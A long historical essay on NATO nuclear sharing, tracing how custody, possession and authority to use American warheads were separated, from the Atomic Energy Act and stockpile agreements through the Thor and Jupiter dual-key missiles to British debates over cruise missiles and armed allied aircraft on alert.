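# Dual-key custody of NATO nuclear weapons: separating possession from authority to use, and what it implies for AI-run militaries

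## Possession and authority in NATO's nuclear arrangements

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear weapons in allied countries for those countries' forces to use in a war. The arrangement dates from the late 1950s and continues in Europe today, where NATO still describes American control and custody of the weapons as absolute. The ally provides the operating force, meaning the aircraft or missiles and the people who run them. The United States provides the weapons and a custodial unit, a small detachment of American troops that holds the weapons until it is ordered to hand them over.

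An army normally has possession and custody of its weapons as well as the authority to use them. NATO's nuclear arrangements separate the three, and much of the history of nuclear sharing is an argument over how far they can be separated. Possession means physically holding a weapon. Custody is the responsibility for guarding it, accounting for it and controlling access to it. Authority to use is the right to order that someone fire or drop it. When an allied pilot sits in a fuelled jet carrying an American bomb, one can argue that the pilot possesses the bomb, although a US custodial unit has custody of it and the authority to use it lies in Washington.

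### Why the allies got the weapons and the United States kept the warheads

The military case for nuclear sharing began with the size of the Soviet army. Alberque (2026), in *The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing*, describes sharing as binding American security to Western Europe and offsetting an overwhelming Soviet advantage in conventional forces. NATO planned to counter that advantage by using nuclear weapons early. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the alliance expected to reach nuclear decisions, cites a 1954 strategy paper, MC 48, that called it militarily essential for NATO forces to be able to use nuclear weapons from the outset. It also reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told allied ministers that year that the alliance must treat atomic weapons as having become "conventional". Planning for early nuclear use made little sense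 if most of the front-line armies had no nuclear weapons to fire.

There were also political reasons for sharing nuclear weapons. At Bonn in May 1957, ministers declared in NATO's *Ministerial Communiqué* that, until an acceptable disarmament agreement existed, no power could claim the right to deny the alliance modern arms. France proposed a common stockpile there. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and European governments began to doubt that an American president would use nuclear weapons on their behalf once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Some Europeans wanted a deterrent they could use without Washington's permission. *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959* (1994) reports that several European countries seemed close to acquiring nuclear weapons in those years. Sharing offered them a part in nuclear defence without acquiring their own weapons.

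American law forbade handing over the warheads outright, and American officials did not want to give up the decision on when a nuclear war began, although a handover would have met the military need just as well. According to the press report *Missile Bases In Europe Planned*, Dulles told reporters in November 1957 that he doubted the need to change the existing system, in which US forces kept "technical custody" of warheads sent abroad.

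The practice of separating a bomb's custodian from its user predates the NATO stockpile and grew out of a dispute within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission custody of every bomb, and the armed forces immediately objected. In November 1947 Brigadier General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the commission, wrote that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. The underlying argument for civilian custody was constitutional, that civilians directly responsible to the president should control such a powerful force. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records that the department did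 not win full custodial rights over the weapons at its own storage sites until 1959.

The separation still applied inside the United States in January 1969, when state National Guard crews manned more than half of the country's active air defence units. The crews were under the operational control of the continental air defence command, but they were not employees of the Defense Department, so they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads for their Nike Hercules missiles. A US custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. American crews at home thus worked under much the same rule as Dutch or Turkish crews, which suggests that distrust of foreigners was not the whole reason for it.

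### What the Atomic Energy Act allowed and forbade

*Public Law 703*, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, set the rules under which the NATO arrangements took shape. Section 92 made it unlawful for any person to transfer, acquire, possess, import or export an atomic weapon, except as the Atomic Energy Commission authorized under section 91. Section 91 let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the Department of Defense, but provided no way to transfer them to another government.

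Congress was more generous with information. Section 144b allowed the Defense Department to share Restricted Data, the legal term for secret atomic information, with an ally or a regional defence organization such as NATO. The permitted purposes were defence planning, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, and judging what an enemy could do. The department could not share information on design and manufacture, but it could tell an ally a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield and effects, and describe the systems for delivering it, as long as this did not reveal how the nuclear components worked. This is roughly the information an air force needs to fit a bomb to an aircraft and train a crew, and it is of little help in building a bomb.

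Any such exchange needed an agreement under section 123. The ally had to guarantee the security of what it received and promise not to pass it on. The president had to determine in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk. The agreement then had to remain before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days. This committee of Congress oversaw nuclear weapons law and policy from 1946 to 1977.

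Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958), which became law on 2 July 1958, loosened these rules without lifting the central ban. Its main changes were:

- Allies could now receive design information where they needed it for a permitted purpose, and Congress added a new purpose, "the development of compatible delivery systems for atomic weapons".
- A new section 91c let the president authorize the sale, lease or loan of non-nuclear parts of weapon systems to an ally, to improve its training and readiness, provided this did not contribute significantly to the ally's ability to design or build a bomb.
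- Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for use in weapons, could go only to a nation that had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain, with bombs of its own, could meet that test.
- Congress took a stronger hand in return. It now had sixty days (thirty during the Congress then sitting) in which it could block an agreement by a resolution of both houses.

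After 1958, an ally without a bomb could buy a nuclear-capable missile, its launcher and the non-nuclear fittings, and could train its crews on them. It could not acquire the warhead, because section 92 still prohibited the transfer of a complete weapon except as section 91 allowed, and section 91 still did not allow such a transfer to a foreign state.

The wording of sections 91 and 92 left two gaps. First, the sections banned transfer and possession but did not mention custody. American officials treated weapons as not transferred as long as US personnel kept custody of them. After inspecting the bases in 1960, members of the Joint Committee disputed whether practice there met that standard. Second, neither section makes an exception for war, although the scheme existed so that the United States could hand weapons to allies in wartime. The ban is still in force and is now broader. The US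 Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* applies to people inside and outside the United States, and to using a weapon as well as possessing one.

### The 1957 decision and the stockpile agreements

The heads of government of all fifteen NATO members met in Paris from 16 to 19 December 1957. It was the first top-level meeting of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conference. Four days before it opened, Dulles explained the stockpile plan to the president and his senior advisers, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). The United States would place warheads at points on the Continent chosen with the advice of General Lauris Norstad, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), a post always held by a US officer who also commands American forces in Europe. Dulles said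 that the nuclear elements would technically stay in American custody, in accordance with existing law. Allied units of several nationalities, trained on the weapons without their warheads, would accompany them.

The word "technically" was well chosen, because the plan put the warhead, the launcher and a trained allied crew close together, and only custody kept them apart.

In NATO's *Declaration* at the end of the meeting, the leaders announced that they would establish stocks of nuclear warheads, "readily available for the defence of the Alliance", and put intermediate-range ballistic missiles at SACEUR's disposal. They left the placement and use of the weapons to be settled later "in agreement with the states directly concerned". The *Declaration* does not mention custody or who would decide on use.

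That left the details to three layers of agreements between the United States and each host. An agreement for cooperation under section 123 covered secret information and equipment, and went to Congress. In 1959 the Joint Committee held hearings on such agreements with Britain, France, Canada, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and West Germany. Diplomats negotiated a stockpile agreement, which covered the weapons. Under that agreement, technical arrangements between the two countries' armed forces covered the duties of guards and crews.

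A State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961 quotes the central terms of a typical stockpile agreement, the one with West Germany. Custody of any atomic weapons that the United States provided "will be the responsibility of the United States", which would assign personnel in the Federal Republic for that purpose. In war, once the weapons were "released by appropriate authority", they would be used under procedures that SACEUR had established.

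State Department officials acknowledged that the agreements neither defined nor implied how the United States would exercise control, and did not commit it to turn weapons over at any particular time. The clauses they quoted did not identify the "appropriate authority". This vagueness suited Washington because it left American commanders free to lock the weapons in storage bunkers or use any other procedure consistent with US law. For the same reason, the department had not asked to see the military's custody procedures before concluding an agreement. It made exceptions when a proposal might involve a real change in custody or control, as with the Genie air-to-air rocket or a scheme to keep weapons aboard foreign warships.

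As a result, the State Department, which was responsible for the promise to allies, did not know how the armed forces were keeping it. When State tried to send people to look at typical sites in the summer of 1960, Norstad objected to a unilateral American inspection of NATO bases, and the one official who set out got no further than Paris. State did not receive copies of the technical arrangements until 30 January 1961. The memorandum concluded that, now that crews were joining warheads to their delivery systems, nobody could judge whether an arrangement was proper without seeing the set-up. It also predicted steady military pressure for refinements that would improve readiness, and called it unwise to assume that the guidelines would hold without periodic visits. The prediction came from an agency arguing for a larger role for itself, but the mechanism is plausible, because every step that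 made a weapon quicker to use also moved it closer to the allied crew.

Host countries noticed the gaps too. Italy asked for the right to authorize the use of all American nuclear weapons on its soil, not only the Jupiter missiles, for which the United States had already conceded a dual-key arrangement. American negotiators first offered the usual wording about procedures established by SACEUR, but this did not satisfy the Italians. By January 1962 the United States had given way and signed a separate "consent" agreement alongside the stockpile agreement.

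### How a weapon changes hands

The clearest official account of the handover is late. It comes from December 1996, in a chapter of a weapon-safety manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). Orders travel down two channels, one belonging to NATO and one to the United States:

1. A major NATO commander sends mission authority to the allied delivery unit. This is its permission to carry out a nuclear mission.
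2. US commanders send transfer authority and release authority to the American custodial unit. Transfer authority lets the custodians hand over the weapon. Release authority lets the allied unit use it. The two normally arrive together.
3. When valid orders have come through both channels, the custodial unit hands the weapon to the allied unit.
4. Until a release order arrives, the custodial unit keeps custody of the weapon, even if the weapon itself has already changed hands. After release it still has to account for the weapon.

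The bomb stays with its guards unless SACEUR's headquarters sends the allied squadron its mission and an American order is also given. According to the manual, the requirement for positive control of nuclear weapons stays the same in a crisis or a war.

The fourth step allows transfer, at least on paper, to come before release. An allied unit would then possess a weapon still in American custody, and that custody would consist of legal responsibility and whatever nearby custodians could do to enforce it. The manual treats this as unusual, but its rule for the period between transfer and release shows that the Defense Department regarded physical possession and custody as separable.

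It is hard to say how long the procedure has existed in this exact form, but its vocabulary dates to at least July 1962. A Defense Department analysis from that month was titled "Considerations Influencing the Transfer, Release and Use of Nuclear Weapons", which lists the three stages in the same order as the manual. By 1996 the department was also relying on hardware, including coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The two-channel procedure does not require such hardware. It works if the custodians refuse to hand over a weapon without an order and can enforce that refusal.

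The two channels are also only partly independent, because one senior officer belongs to both. SACEUR is a NATO commander and, under another title, commands US forces in Europe. The separation matters mainly at lower levels, where the people who hold the weapon and the people who will fly with it answer to different superiors.

The ally's own government has no place in the sequence. It can stop a strike only through its command of the crew, and only if the crew asks for its approval. *No Annihilation Without Representation* reports worries in Europe that national units might use nuclear weapons on SACEUR's orders without first asking their own governments. To prevent this, West Germany proposed in the late 1960s that Bonn would have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces acting under SACEUR.

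### Who could authorize use

On the American side, authority started with the president. In July 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, soon to become chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the chain to President Kennedy as he understood it. The president would release weapons to the US commander in Europe, whose American and allied forces would then use them as the North Atlantic Council or the NATO governments directed. Taylor treated release and the decision to use the weapons as separate acts. He added that nobody had officially defined exactly how the Council would reach that decision.

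Other senior figures in the alliance held different views. General Adolf Heusinger, head of the West German armed forces, believed in 1960 that SACEUR could not authorize the use of a warhead without the Council's unanimous approval. Norstad thought the matter would pass to the Council once the president had released the weapons, though he later suggested that he would have gone straight to the countries concerned. When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests for selective nuclear release, Norstad's successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, said that he put them on the Secretary General's desk and the Secretary General took them from there.

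A president can also give authority in advance, so that a commander under attack need not wait for a call from Washington. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that late in 1958 Eisenhower's advisers asked him to approve a letter of "Instructions for the Expenditure" of nuclear weapons ("expenditure" is the military term for use). Some in the alliance believed by then that American commanders already held delegated authority to fire if attacked. If so, American authorization could in some circumstances have come without a new presidential decision. The letter's existence does not settle whether such authority extended to handing weapons to allied crews.

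Delegation could also cover steps short of use. When the United States brought ground-launched cruise missiles to Europe in the 1980s, American officials distinguished between firing a missile and moving it out of its base so that it would survive an attack. They held that the authority to move it could be delegated to commanders.

The United States promised its allies as little consultation as it could. Dulles told the North Atlantic Council in 1954 that Washington would consult them, but that there would sometimes be no time to do so. In 1957 he told the National Security Council that the United States must be able to act almost instantly against Soviet probes. A defence policy paper of 1958 warned against any appearance that the North Atlantic Council, or a single member, had a veto.

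The alliance's first agreed text on the subject, the Athens Guidelines of May 1962, graded the promise by the kind of attack:

| Soviet action | What the guidelines offered |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on NATO | Extremely limited possibilities of consultation |
| Large-scale conventional attack | Members anticipated that consultation would take place |
| Smaller or more ambiguous aggression that conventional forces could not hold | Prior consultation in the Council before any nuclear use |

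In 1968 NATO's members agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: the country on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, the country that supplied the warheads, and the country that supplied or manned the delivery systems. This gave none of them a veto. According to an American report of 1985, consultation was not mandatory, and the chain of command did not require it for a release.

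Some European officials shared the American reluctance to give allies a say in nuclear use. A veto was attractive because it would let an ally stop the United States from fighting a nuclear war across its territory. But each government able to block a launch also gave Moscow a reason to doubt that a launch would come. In 1963 Klaus Knorr, a nuclear strategist, proposed that five member states decide by majority in wartime. This was unrealistic, because three non-nuclear members could have outvoted the United States and Britain on the use of nuclear weapons. West German officials saw advantages in leaving the decision in Washington, since a slow decision could mean fighting with nuclear weapons deep inside Germany. In the 1950s, some in the Danish government feared that if the public knew Denmark had a say, it would press the government hard to oppose a launch.

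NATO rehearsed consultation on nuclear use in its exercises. In a 1975 exercise, commanders sent requests to the allied governments' representatives at NATO headquarters, and the Secretary General then passed the representatives' views to the nuclear powers. American officials worried about how long the messages took. The exercises are weak evidence of what would have happened in a war, because the people playing political leaders were usually military staff or officials who would not have had that responsibility in a real crisis.

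### Three meanings of "dual key"

Officials and historians have used "dual key" for quite different arrangements, and what happens when one government refuses depends on the arrangement.

The term "dual key" was literal on some missiles, where an allied officer and an American officer each had a key and a launch required both. Either officer could prevent a launch by withholding a key, whatever the two governments had promised each other.

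More often, "dual key" refers to the two chains of command, whether or not there is a physical lock. The United States can withhold the weapon, and the ally can withhold the aircraft and crew. This arrangement depends on possession, because once the weapon is on the allied aircraft, an American refusal is only as effective as the custodians' ability to enforce it.

The loosest use of "dual key" covers a political promise to decide jointly. Since the early Cold War, American presidents and British prime ministers have renewed understandings about American nuclear forces in Britain. By 1961 the two leaders had agreed to speak personally and decide jointly before certain forces based there used American nuclear weapons. Murphy and Dean (1958), signing for the two governments, had set out procedures for the period before such forces went into action, with separate provisions for early intelligence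 of an attack and for the short warning that radar might give. But where both the weapons and the crews were American, Britain had only a promise. If Britain had refused, the United States would have broken the agreement by going ahead, but the refusal would not have stopped a launch.

When American cruise missiles were due to arrive in 1983, British ministers discussed asking for a dual key, which they described as a move from "joint decision" to "joint control". They decided against it, partly because the request would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and partly because Italy would then want the same. Even without a dual key, Britain had some influence over a launch. The missiles could be fired from inside their bases, but the plan was to drive them to firing areas first, which required the host country's authorities to cooperate. A 1985 US Senate report called this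 "an effective potential veto".

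## Missiles with two keys: Thor in Britain, Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

Two American missiles, Thor and Jupiter, had a literal dual key. Each could carry a nuclear warhead about 1,500 miles. Between 1959 and 1962 the United States deployed 60 Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. The host countries owned the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads.

### The Thor agreement

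Harold Macmillan and President Eisenhower agreed in principle on the Thor deployment at Bermuda in March 1957, while repairing relations after the Suez crisis. Settling the details took almost another year. Washington proposed to staff the sites with American servicemen, but the British government, under political pressure at home, disliked the idea. Under the compromise described in the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Royal Air Force (RAF) would operate the missiles, the United States would pay the dollar costs, and Britain would set aside £10 million to build the sites.

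The two keys were a response to the same domestic pressure. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that the Labour opposition was attacking the government over how little it knew about or controlled American nuclear operations in Britain. British negotiators asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. They got some actual control, because a draft of late January 1958 set out a procedure in which each country would have its own key. The two governments signed the final agreement on 22 February. It required them to decide jointly on any launch, taking account of the situation and of their NATO commitment to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

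The US Strategic Air Command and RAF Bomber Command controlled the Thor missiles. SACEUR had no control over them, so Thor was not a NATO weapon in the sense that Jupiter was. The missiles stood in groups of three at twenty sites, made up of four main bases (Driffield, Hemswell, Feltwell and North Luffenham) and four satellite stations around each. Bomber Command declared the first missiles operational in June 1959 and completed the deployment in April 1960. Each missile carried a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

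### What each key did

A launch took about fifteen minutes. One RAF launch control officer described five phases to Twigge and Scott:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
2. They drew back the shelter, raised the missile and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel and checked the target and the valves again.
4. They switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
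5. They received authenticated launch codes, the officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

The crew could pause eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright but empty, or two minutes from launch, with it fuelled.

Each country sent its orders through its own chain of command. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division to the squadron, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. The RAF officer's key initiated the launch and the American officer's key armed the warhead, so either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to turn his key.

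The British veto over Thor was stronger than the American one. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The US Air Force and Douglas, the manufacturer, immediately began correcting the fault in every missile, and both governments played the incident down. Another launch officer recalled that working out ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. The Americans never fitted Thor with coded locks. Twigge and Scott conclude that British crews might just have been able to arm their missiles in a crisis without American consent. They think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because the RAF supplied everyone who took part in a launch except one American serviceman.

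So the host country had firmer physical control than the United States, although the key system is usually discussed as a way for the United States to restrain its allies. To fire the Thors over British objections, an American president would have needed a British crew to disobey its own government.

### Fitting the warheads

The original plan kept the warheads in central storage until the international situation worsened. Planners estimated that making the missiles ready would take 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, and 15 minutes if they were already fitted. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected only 24 hours' strategic warning of a heavy Soviet attack, which would have made missiles without warheads largely useless. The RAF wanted the warheads fitted, and US Senator Stuart Symington threatened to complain to Congress about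 the slow response. The British government hesitated, partly because of the remote risk that lightning might set off a warhead. The decision to fit the warheads came in May 1960.

Before Thor, an RAF crew that wanted a warhead would have had to get it out of an American store. With Thor, the warhead was already on the crew's missile, and the American key was the main thing keeping the crew from using it.

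The Pentagon's official custody history, published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), gives the Defense Department's argument that this arrangement was still American custody. With slower weapons, custodians could hold back a vital part until release, such as the plug that armed the warhead. Doing the same with a Thor or Jupiter would have delayed the launch too much and might have made the system less safe. The department relied instead on countdown steps that needed the custodial unit's knowledge and participation and, at the final moment, on the agreement between the governments and the American officer's control of the launch. It conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but argued that the American officer's overriding power to stop a launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead.

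Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, rejected this in a letter to the secretary of state on 16 May 1960. He pointed out that if holding one firing key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally could claim exclusive custody too, since it held the other. His objection is hard to answer. The key let an American officer prevent a launch, but the British officer could do that too, and US law forbade a foreign government to possess the weapon, whether or not it could fire it.

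James Ramey, the committee's executive director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that nobody had officially told the committee about the two-key arrangement until it asked. Reporters had meanwhile toured a Thor base and published photographs of the keys, although the Defense Department still classified the arrangement as secret. Ramey thought the United States had at most joint possession of the warheads.

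In September 1960, the Defense Department wrote to the committee about a "significant change in procedures" at the Thor sites. State Department officials who mentioned the letter the following February did not describe the change. Anderson had already complained in May about the fitting of the warheads, so the letter may have concerned something else, such as how the custodians worked once the warheads were in place.

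### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

The Jupiters came under SACEUR, which added a third party to the launch decision. According to Seydi's *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), SACEUR would decide whether to launch the missiles in Turkey, but only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. Seydi calls the ownership and custody arrangements confusing, and at the height of the Cuban missile crisis Macmillan's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey.

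In Italy, the Italian air force took over ten launch positions, with three Jupiter missiles each, between July 1960 and June 1961. Turkey signed its agreement in October 1959 for 15 missiles at five sites near Izmir, and the squadron became operational in March 1962, according to the National Security Archive. To meet the schedule, US Air Force crews manned the Turkish sites at first. The first three missiles passed to the Turkish air force only in October 1962, and Americans still controlled the arming of the warheads. While Americans both operated the missiles and held custody of the warheads, Turkey's ability to refuse a launch depended more on the agreement than on anything a Turkish officer could withhold.

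American legislators trusted the two keys much less in these countries than in Britain. In June 1960 Ramey drafted an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act that would have allowed joint possession with British forces, or with a multinational NATO force, but not with any single country on the Continent. At a Jupiter site with its warheads fitted, that multinational force would have held the second key. He worried that after a coup, "trigger happy" officers in a host country might take over a missile base and start a war. An American officer with a key is a serious obstacle to a disciplined crew acting on orders, but much less of one to soldiers willing to take the key from him.

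Members of the Joint Committee visited nuclear sites in eight countries late in 1960. According to a State Department summary of their study, released by the National Security Archive, they found a Jupiter site in Italy vulnerable, opposed building the five sites in Turkey, and suggested Polaris missiles instead. The official who wrote the summary thought they were assuming that only Britain could be a reliable partner for land-based nuclear weapons. Representative Chet Holifield, who had led the tour and visited an Italian base, warned of coups and a shortage of custodians. The committee also wanted coded locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, which would have included the Jupiters.

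### The key on the wall

In 1960, newspapers in London and Paris printed a picture of an American major at a Thor site with a set of keys hanging from his neck. A picture beside it showed the lock the keys fitted, on a switch marked "War" and "Peace". *Time* explained that the pictures were meant to reassure people.

At a briefing in 1961, Marvin Stern told Dean Acheson that a congressman visiting a control room had found the US key hanging on the wall. Stern, a Pentagon official responsible for research on strategic weapons, had spent six months studying how safe such weapons were from accident and misuse. Acheson, the former secretary of state, was reviewing NATO policy for President Kennedy. The story survives in a single sentence of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. Stern told it to illustrate what the note-taker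 called "the fallibility of the 'two key' theory".

The memorandum names neither the congressman nor the site, and Stern was repeating someone else's story. It is unclear whether the missiles had warheads fitted, or whether an American officer was standing next to the key. But Stern's conclusion does not depend on those details. Two keys divide control only if two people, answerable to two governments, each hold one. If the same crew can reach both, the second key adds a step to the launch without requiring a second decision. Governments could write the two-key rule into an agreement and manufacturers could build it into a control panel, but it still depended on an officer keeping his key with him on every shift for years.

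Stern did not claim that every site was like this. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the same meeting that the American military had been operating illegally in Europe, but added that the Thors in Britain seemed to follow legal procedures. The remedies they discussed would have kept the requirement for two consents and made it harder to bypass. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, suggested giving host countries their own "Go" code, so that a strike would need two codes. Henry Owen of the State Department learned that requiring separate signals from SACEUR, the United States and the host would be perfectly feasible.

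### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis, the most serious test of the Thor arrangement, showed that the keys controlled the launch but not the preparations for it. On the morning of 27 October, Macmillan told the chief of the air staff that he wanted no overt preparations and did not want Bomber Command alerted, though it should be ready to act. Later that day Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, put his force on a higher alert. The RAF had 59 of the 60 Thors ready to fire within fifteen minutes, whereas normally about 65 per cent were at a high state of readiness. Cross's order was within his standing powers, and Twigge and Scott find no evidence that he defied his government.

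He apparently did not consult the Americans about the missiles. He could hardly have hidden the alert from them, because American officers were at every site and reported to the 7th Air Division. But they could not veto it, and it is unclear whether anyone senior in Washington heard about it. One of the two governments could therefore bring the jointly controlled missiles to within minutes of launch by itself. That might have looked to the Soviet Union much like a decision to use them.

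Macmillan also treated the missiles as something Britain could bargain with. On 26 October he told Kennedy that Britain was willing to immobilize the Thors under United Nations supervision during negotiations, if that would help the Soviet Union save face. Kennedy promised to look into it, but Twigge and Scott find no sign of further interest. Kennedy did not want to draw attention to the Jupiters. Senior American officials, including Kennedy, also worried that someone might fire the Jupiters in Turkey without authority, a fear with no British equivalent.

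Britain decided in July 1962 to retire Thor, which was expensive and too vulnerable to survive a Soviet first strike, and the last missiles left their stations in August 1963. The United States removed the Jupiters under a secret deal with Moscow that had helped to end the Cuban crisis. The US Air Force began dismantling them in April 1963, according to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023).

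### Cruise missiles without a British key

Britain next took land-based American missiles twenty years later, without asking for a key. After NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe, the British government agreed to accept 160 ground-launched cruise missiles, which the United States would own and operate. Britain would rely on the 1951–52 understanding that the use of American bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision".

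That understanding had always been hard to reconcile with the president's authority over American weapons. Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament, shows the defence minister Harold Watkinson telling MPs that American aircraft needed a joint decision to use the bases. He also said that the president had "the ultimate decision over all American nuclear weapons" and was pledged to consult as far as time allowed. The Labour MP Tom Driberg asked whether such consultation was the same as a joint decision. Watkinson replied that the agreement with Britain was a separate matter and still required a joint decision.

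William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister, argued for a physical veto in the Commons on 7 February 1983. He still supported the 1979 decision, so he was not arguing against nuclear weapons. He defined a dual key as a system in which nobody could launch a missile or arm its warhead without explicit decisions by the president and the prime minister, "separately conveyed", and carried out in the firing system by personnel of both countries (Hansard, 1983). Thor had worked much like this. Rodgers pointed out that the Thor agreement required a joint decision to launch, whereas the understanding that covered cruise missiles mentioned only the use of bases. He asked whether "use" included launching a missile and arming it. Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, declined to go into detail, saying that every government since 1952 had done the same.

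David Penhaligon, a Liberal MP, argued that a "maverick President" could fire missiles from Britain whatever the British government did, and that the prime minister should have a physical "No". He was willing to vote for cruise missiles in some circumstances, but only if they came with dual control.

Blaker answered that the arrangement went well beyond consultation and was a commitment to decide jointly. He argued that a dual key had always gone with ownership. Britain had owned the Thors, and could have had a key to the cruise missiles by buying them and providing the crews. That would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds and required well over a thousand extra servicemen. Rodgers doubted that the Americans would insist on Britain buying the missiles. Blaker admitted that the government had not discussed the question with them, because it was satisfied with the existing arrangement.

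In public, the government objected mainly to the cost, and Blaker said that there was "no point of principle". A month later, ministers raised other objections in private. The UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), the minutes of a meeting that Margaret Thatcher chaired on 8 March, records the argument that any dual-key system would deter the Soviet Union less than a single-key one. Asking for a dual key would also signal distrust of the Americans, which might damage cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying from the United States. It might even undo the whole NATO deployment, because West Germany had agreed to take the missiles only if another European country did so on similar terms, and it could not accept even a share in control of missiles that could reach Soviet territory.

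Ministers also thought that a veto would achieve little. They found it hardly conceivable that a president would ignore the understanding, and if he expected Britain to refuse, he could use the many other weapons under sole American control. This is a good reason not to expect a British key to prevent a nuclear war, but it does not address Penhaligon's concern about whether anyone could fire from British soil against the British government's will.

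The government's critics were not only on the opposition benches. About 35 Conservative MPs had signed a motion calling for a dual key before its sponsor, Alan Clark, agreed to withdraw it. Ministers had responded by telling the public that joint decision meant "joint control", a phrase that alarmed Washington. The Cabinet looked for ways to strengthen the promise without a key:

- The prime minister's consent might travel separately, through British channels, to the base, where an order to fire would not be valid until it arrived.
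- Britain would seek a joint decision before the missiles left their bases as well as before launch, although SACEUR could disperse them in an emergency to save them from attack.
- The RAF would add some 200 men to the 220 already promised for the guard force, bringing the British share of the total force to as much as two-thirds.
- The president might state publicly that he would not contemplate releasing nuclear weapons based in Britain without the prime minister's part in the decision.

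The first idea would have resembled Rodgers's separately conveyed decisions, but it would still have relied on an American crew not to launch without the confirmation. The guards gave Britain more physical influence, at least over missiles on the move. When the missiles arrived in November 1983, the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told MPs that they could leave Greenham Common only with a joint British and American force (Hansard, 1983).

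## Armed allied aircraft on alert

Thor's control panel had a lock for an American key, but the allied fighter-bombers that carried American bombs had nothing comparable. A pilot could take off without any American having to act. Even so, around 1959 the United States began leaving nuclear bombs on some of these aircraft in peacetime. The aircraft stood on quick reaction alert (QRA), ready to take off within minutes.

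Allied aircraft on alert were armed in advance to save time. Williams (1961), in *General Norstad’s Visit to [Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands]*, recorded that the conventional squadron at a Dutch base would need three and a quarter hours, without warning, to get 18 aircraft into the air. A second squadron, evidently nuclear, would need five and a half hours, and fetching and loading the bombs presumably took up much of the difference. A surprise attack could have destroyed the base long before then. Americans would not have had time to bring a bomb out of a bunker for an aircraft that had to leave in five minutes.

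When an allied aircraft stood on alert, most of the handover from the American custodians to the ally had happened before any release order. The bomb was already attached to the aircraft on an allied base, and an allied pilot was a short run away. The American guard only had to let the aircraft go.

The United States insisted that the loaded aircraft stay on the ground. According to N.Z. Press Association's *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in November 1965, allied aircraft with American warheads could not fly patrols and waited near the end of the runway. About three years earlier, the Defense Department had moved to let British and Belgian pilots fly with American nuclear air-to-air missiles, which would have put the weapons out of reach of any custodian on the ground. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy stopped the plan at the last minute.

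### One American inside the fence

Wiesner described an alert site to Acheson on 21 February 1961, at the briefing where Stern told the story of the key on the wall. Two F-84F fighter-bombers, each carrying an American bomb, stood inside a fence, ready to take off within five minutes. Four guards stood outside the fence. One American serviceman inside it had custody of both bombs, and an American officer sat beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Censors blacked out the host country and the guards' nationality in the State Department's note of the meeting. The guards were almost certainly allied, since Wiesner was explaining how little protected the bombs from the ally.

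This arrangement split the custodian's job between two people. The officer would learn by telephone whether anyone had released the weapons. If nobody had, the serviceman beside the aircraft would have to act, but the note does not record how the officer would reach him. The fence and the four guards could keep strangers out but would not stop the pilots, who had to be able to reach their aircraft quickly. Wiesner thought it clear that if the allies "were so minded they could take off" with the bombs on board. This was one of the arrangements he considered illegal, and the Joint Committee was already making the same charge.

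Wiesner accepted that nuclear weapons in Europe had some deterrent effect, because they made both sides extremely cautious. But he compared keeping them there to putting a stick of dynamite in one's house as a reminder of the danger of fire.

According to the 1965 newspaper report, a representative of the Atomic Energy Commission gave Kennedy a blunter version of the same warning at a White House meeting in late 1961, asking whether he realized that "a Belgian pilot could start World War III". The report's sources said that nobody had told the president specifically about these arrangements before then. That is surprising, because his science adviser, Wiesner, had described them to Acheson nine months earlier.

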